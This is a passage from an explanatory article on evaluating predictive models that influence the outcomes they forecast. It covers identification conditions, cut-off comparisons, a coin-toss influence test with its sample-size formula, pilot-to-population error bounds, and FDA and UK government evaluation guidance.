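- **The predictor is more complicated than the direct effect of the features.** Suppose the forecast is 0.5x + x², while debt itself raises default in a straight line. Any curve in the default rate must then come from the forecast.
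- **The predictions fall into separate categories.** If the bank only labels borrowers "high risk" or "low risk", the label changes suddenly at the cut-off while the effect of debt changes smoothly. A sudden jump in defaults there must come from the label.

The second and third situations also require the effects of the features and the prediction to simply add up. This fails if, for example, a bad forecast does more damage to people with large debts. The second also requires knowing that the direct effect of debt is linear, which the bank's records can't confirm. Adding noise is the safest of the three because it needs neither assumption.

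Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the method on US census data with simulated effects. When none of the three conditions held, including the prediction made the second model worse than leaving it out, because the model attributed the features' effect to the prediction. When any one of them held, the second model was about as accurate as one trained on data from the new predictor. With 200,000 records, even a little noise was enough. With 5,000, the errors grew as the new predictor moved further from the old one, so the researchers recommend changing a predictor in small steps.

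### People on either side of a cut-off

The third situation resembles the cut-off comparison that researchers used to evaluate Wisconsin's dropout warnings. That comparison doesn't assume that effects are additive, but without that assumption its result applies only near the cut-off. The comparison is possible only if the institution saved the scores.

If staff don't always follow the label, the comparison needs an adjustment. Suppose a "high risk" label raises the share of students who get tutoring from 20% to 60%, and raises the graduation rate by 2 percentage points. If the label works only through tutoring, then tutoring raised the graduation rate by 2/0.4 = 5 percentage points among the students who got it because of the label.

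Comparing people just above and just below a cut-off can miss harm that affects both groups. At the job center, everyone's chance of finding work fell by 5 points, so the comparison would show no effect.

When there aren't enough places for everyone with the same score, the institution can draw lots, which allows a better comparison. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites an early study that used this approach to evaluate compulsory services for people at risk of long-term unemployment.

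### Testing for influence with coin tosses

Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, ask only whether predictions affect the outcome at all. An institution can run their test while it is still collecting data, before it trains a model:

1. For each case, toss a coin to choose a prediction of 0 or 1.
2. Act on the prediction and record the outcome.
3. Use a chi-squared test to check whether the outcome is significantly more common in one group than in the other.

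The coin flip matters because a good model gives different predictions to people who already differ, so their outcomes would differ even if the predictions had no effect.

Suppose the outcome happens with probability a after a prediction of 0 and with probability b after a prediction of 1. Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate that each group needs

N = 3.84 × [2(a + b) − (a + b)²] / [2(a − b)²]

cases to detect the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the probabilities are 40% and 50%, this gives 190 cases per group. If they are 40% and 41%, it gives more than 18,000. These numbers are optimistic. With exactly N cases per group, a typical result only just reaches significance, so the test misses a real effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many cases.

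Gower-Winter and Krempl also applied the test to data from ZOZOTOWN, an online fashion store that had placed some recommended items at random on the left, center or right of the page. They treated the position as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect in the men's data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000. A position on a page isn't really a prediction, so the example is more useful as a trial of the method than as evidence about predictions.

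The test compares averages, so it can miss effects that cancel out. A significant result shows that the predictions influence the outcome, but whether that influence is harmful depends on what the outcome means for people.

### What experiments cost

A trial may withhold help that works. Withholding it is easier to justify when nobody yet knows whether a new tool helps, or when there aren't enough places for everyone. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues think lending regulations currently make it impossible to assign interest rates at random, although lenders in South Africa and Mexico have done so in tests.

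Results can also take years. By the time a school learns whether a warning helps students graduate, it may have replaced the model. But an earlier or more convenient measure can mislead. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* describes a US healthcare algorithm that seemed well calibrated for both Black and white patients when evaluators used healthcare costs to measure need. Black patients typically had lower costs than white patients with similar needs, because they faced more barriers to care. More direct measures of health revealed large racial disparities. A randomized trial that recorded only costs could have been misleading in the same way.

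People in a trial may also affect each other. Suppose 100 job seekers compete for 60 jobs, and a random half get training. If the trained people take 36 of the jobs and the others take 24, the employment rate will be 24 percentage points higher in the trained group. But if all 100 were trained, still only 60 would have jobs. Randomizing whole towns would give a better estimate if people mostly compete for jobs within their own town, but 20 towns provide far less information than thousands of independent people.

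### From a pilot to everyone

Even without such competition, a pilot may not show how a full launch will go. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study a model trained on a sample of people who have already reacted to its predictions. In the worst case, the reactions of people in the sample make the predictions come true, while those of the wider population make them fail. For example, a company might test a navigation app's forecasts on San Francisco drivers who behave as predicted, then launch the app across the Bay Area, where drivers do the opposite.

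Rodemann and colleagues prove upper limits on how much larger a model's error can be in the population than in the sample. These limits rise with the share of people in the sample whose data changed in response to predictions. They illustrate this with German records of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012. For 1,816 of them, at least one recorded feature changed within 14 days. With 95% probability, the model's average logarithmic loss in the population exceeds its loss in the sample by no more than about 0.3. Ordinary sampling error accounts for only 0.01 of this limit, and the other 0.29 comes from the 3% whose data changed.

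That guarantee is weak, since always forecasting 50% has a loss of only 0.69. It also describes the worst case, so the actual gap could be much smaller. For a wider launch, Rodemann and colleagues suggest using the first model, trained before anyone reacted, and estimating from the later data how strongly the population will respond.

They describe a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it, because the limit on prediction error rises as a job center helps more people. That limit does not apply to welfare, so a center that trains more people may be less sure of its forecasts and still get more of them into work.

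### What official guidance asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the safety and effectiveness of medical devices, which include only some of the AI used in healthcare, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The agency's draft guidance for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, is not binding. The law firm Fenwick's summary, *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, reports that the draft expects manufacturers to provide objective evidence that a device performs predictably and reliably, with measures such as the AUC, and to watch for changes in performance after launch. The FDA has put the final version on the "B-list" of its planned guidance.

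These checks mainly concern accuracy, and the tumor model that led a hospital to treat the wrong patients would have passed a check of its AUC. Van Amsterdam and colleagues note that several medical guidelines and reviews also treat accuracy in validation studies as enough to justify using a model in patient care.

The UK government asks its departments for evidence of the effects of AI systems. Its *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, leaves technical testing to other assessments and tells evaluators to consider randomized trials first. Evaluators can randomize who gets access to a system, when people get access, or who is encouraged to use it. If none of these is feasible, the guidance suggests alternatives such as cut-off comparisons and staggered launches. It also asks evaluators to check whether effects differ between groups.

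Global Government Forum's *New guidance issued to help UK government departments evaluate AI's impact* reports that AI systems are expected to need more substantial evaluation than other programs. The Civil Service's *Major shift in government evaluation as Magenta Book is updated* (2026) describes a revision of the UK's general evaluation handbook. The revision adds an annex on "Test and Learn", which means improving a program through repeated tests before assessing its full impact.

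Few such evaluations exist so far, according to the AI guidance, and one of its hypothetical cases shows how easily a department can miss the chance. An AI system warns doctors when patients with chronic lung disease are getting worse. About 300 medical practices volunteer for a pilot, and a year later every practice in England gets the system. Evaluators arrive a year after that, too late for a randomized trial. They match the pilot's 13,000 or so patients with similar patients elsewhere and compare how hospital admissions changed during the pilot year. Their result could still be wrong if the volunteer practices differed from the others in ways nobody recorded. If more practices had volunteered than the pilot could take, choosing among them by lottery would have removed that doubt without reducing the number of patients who had the system.
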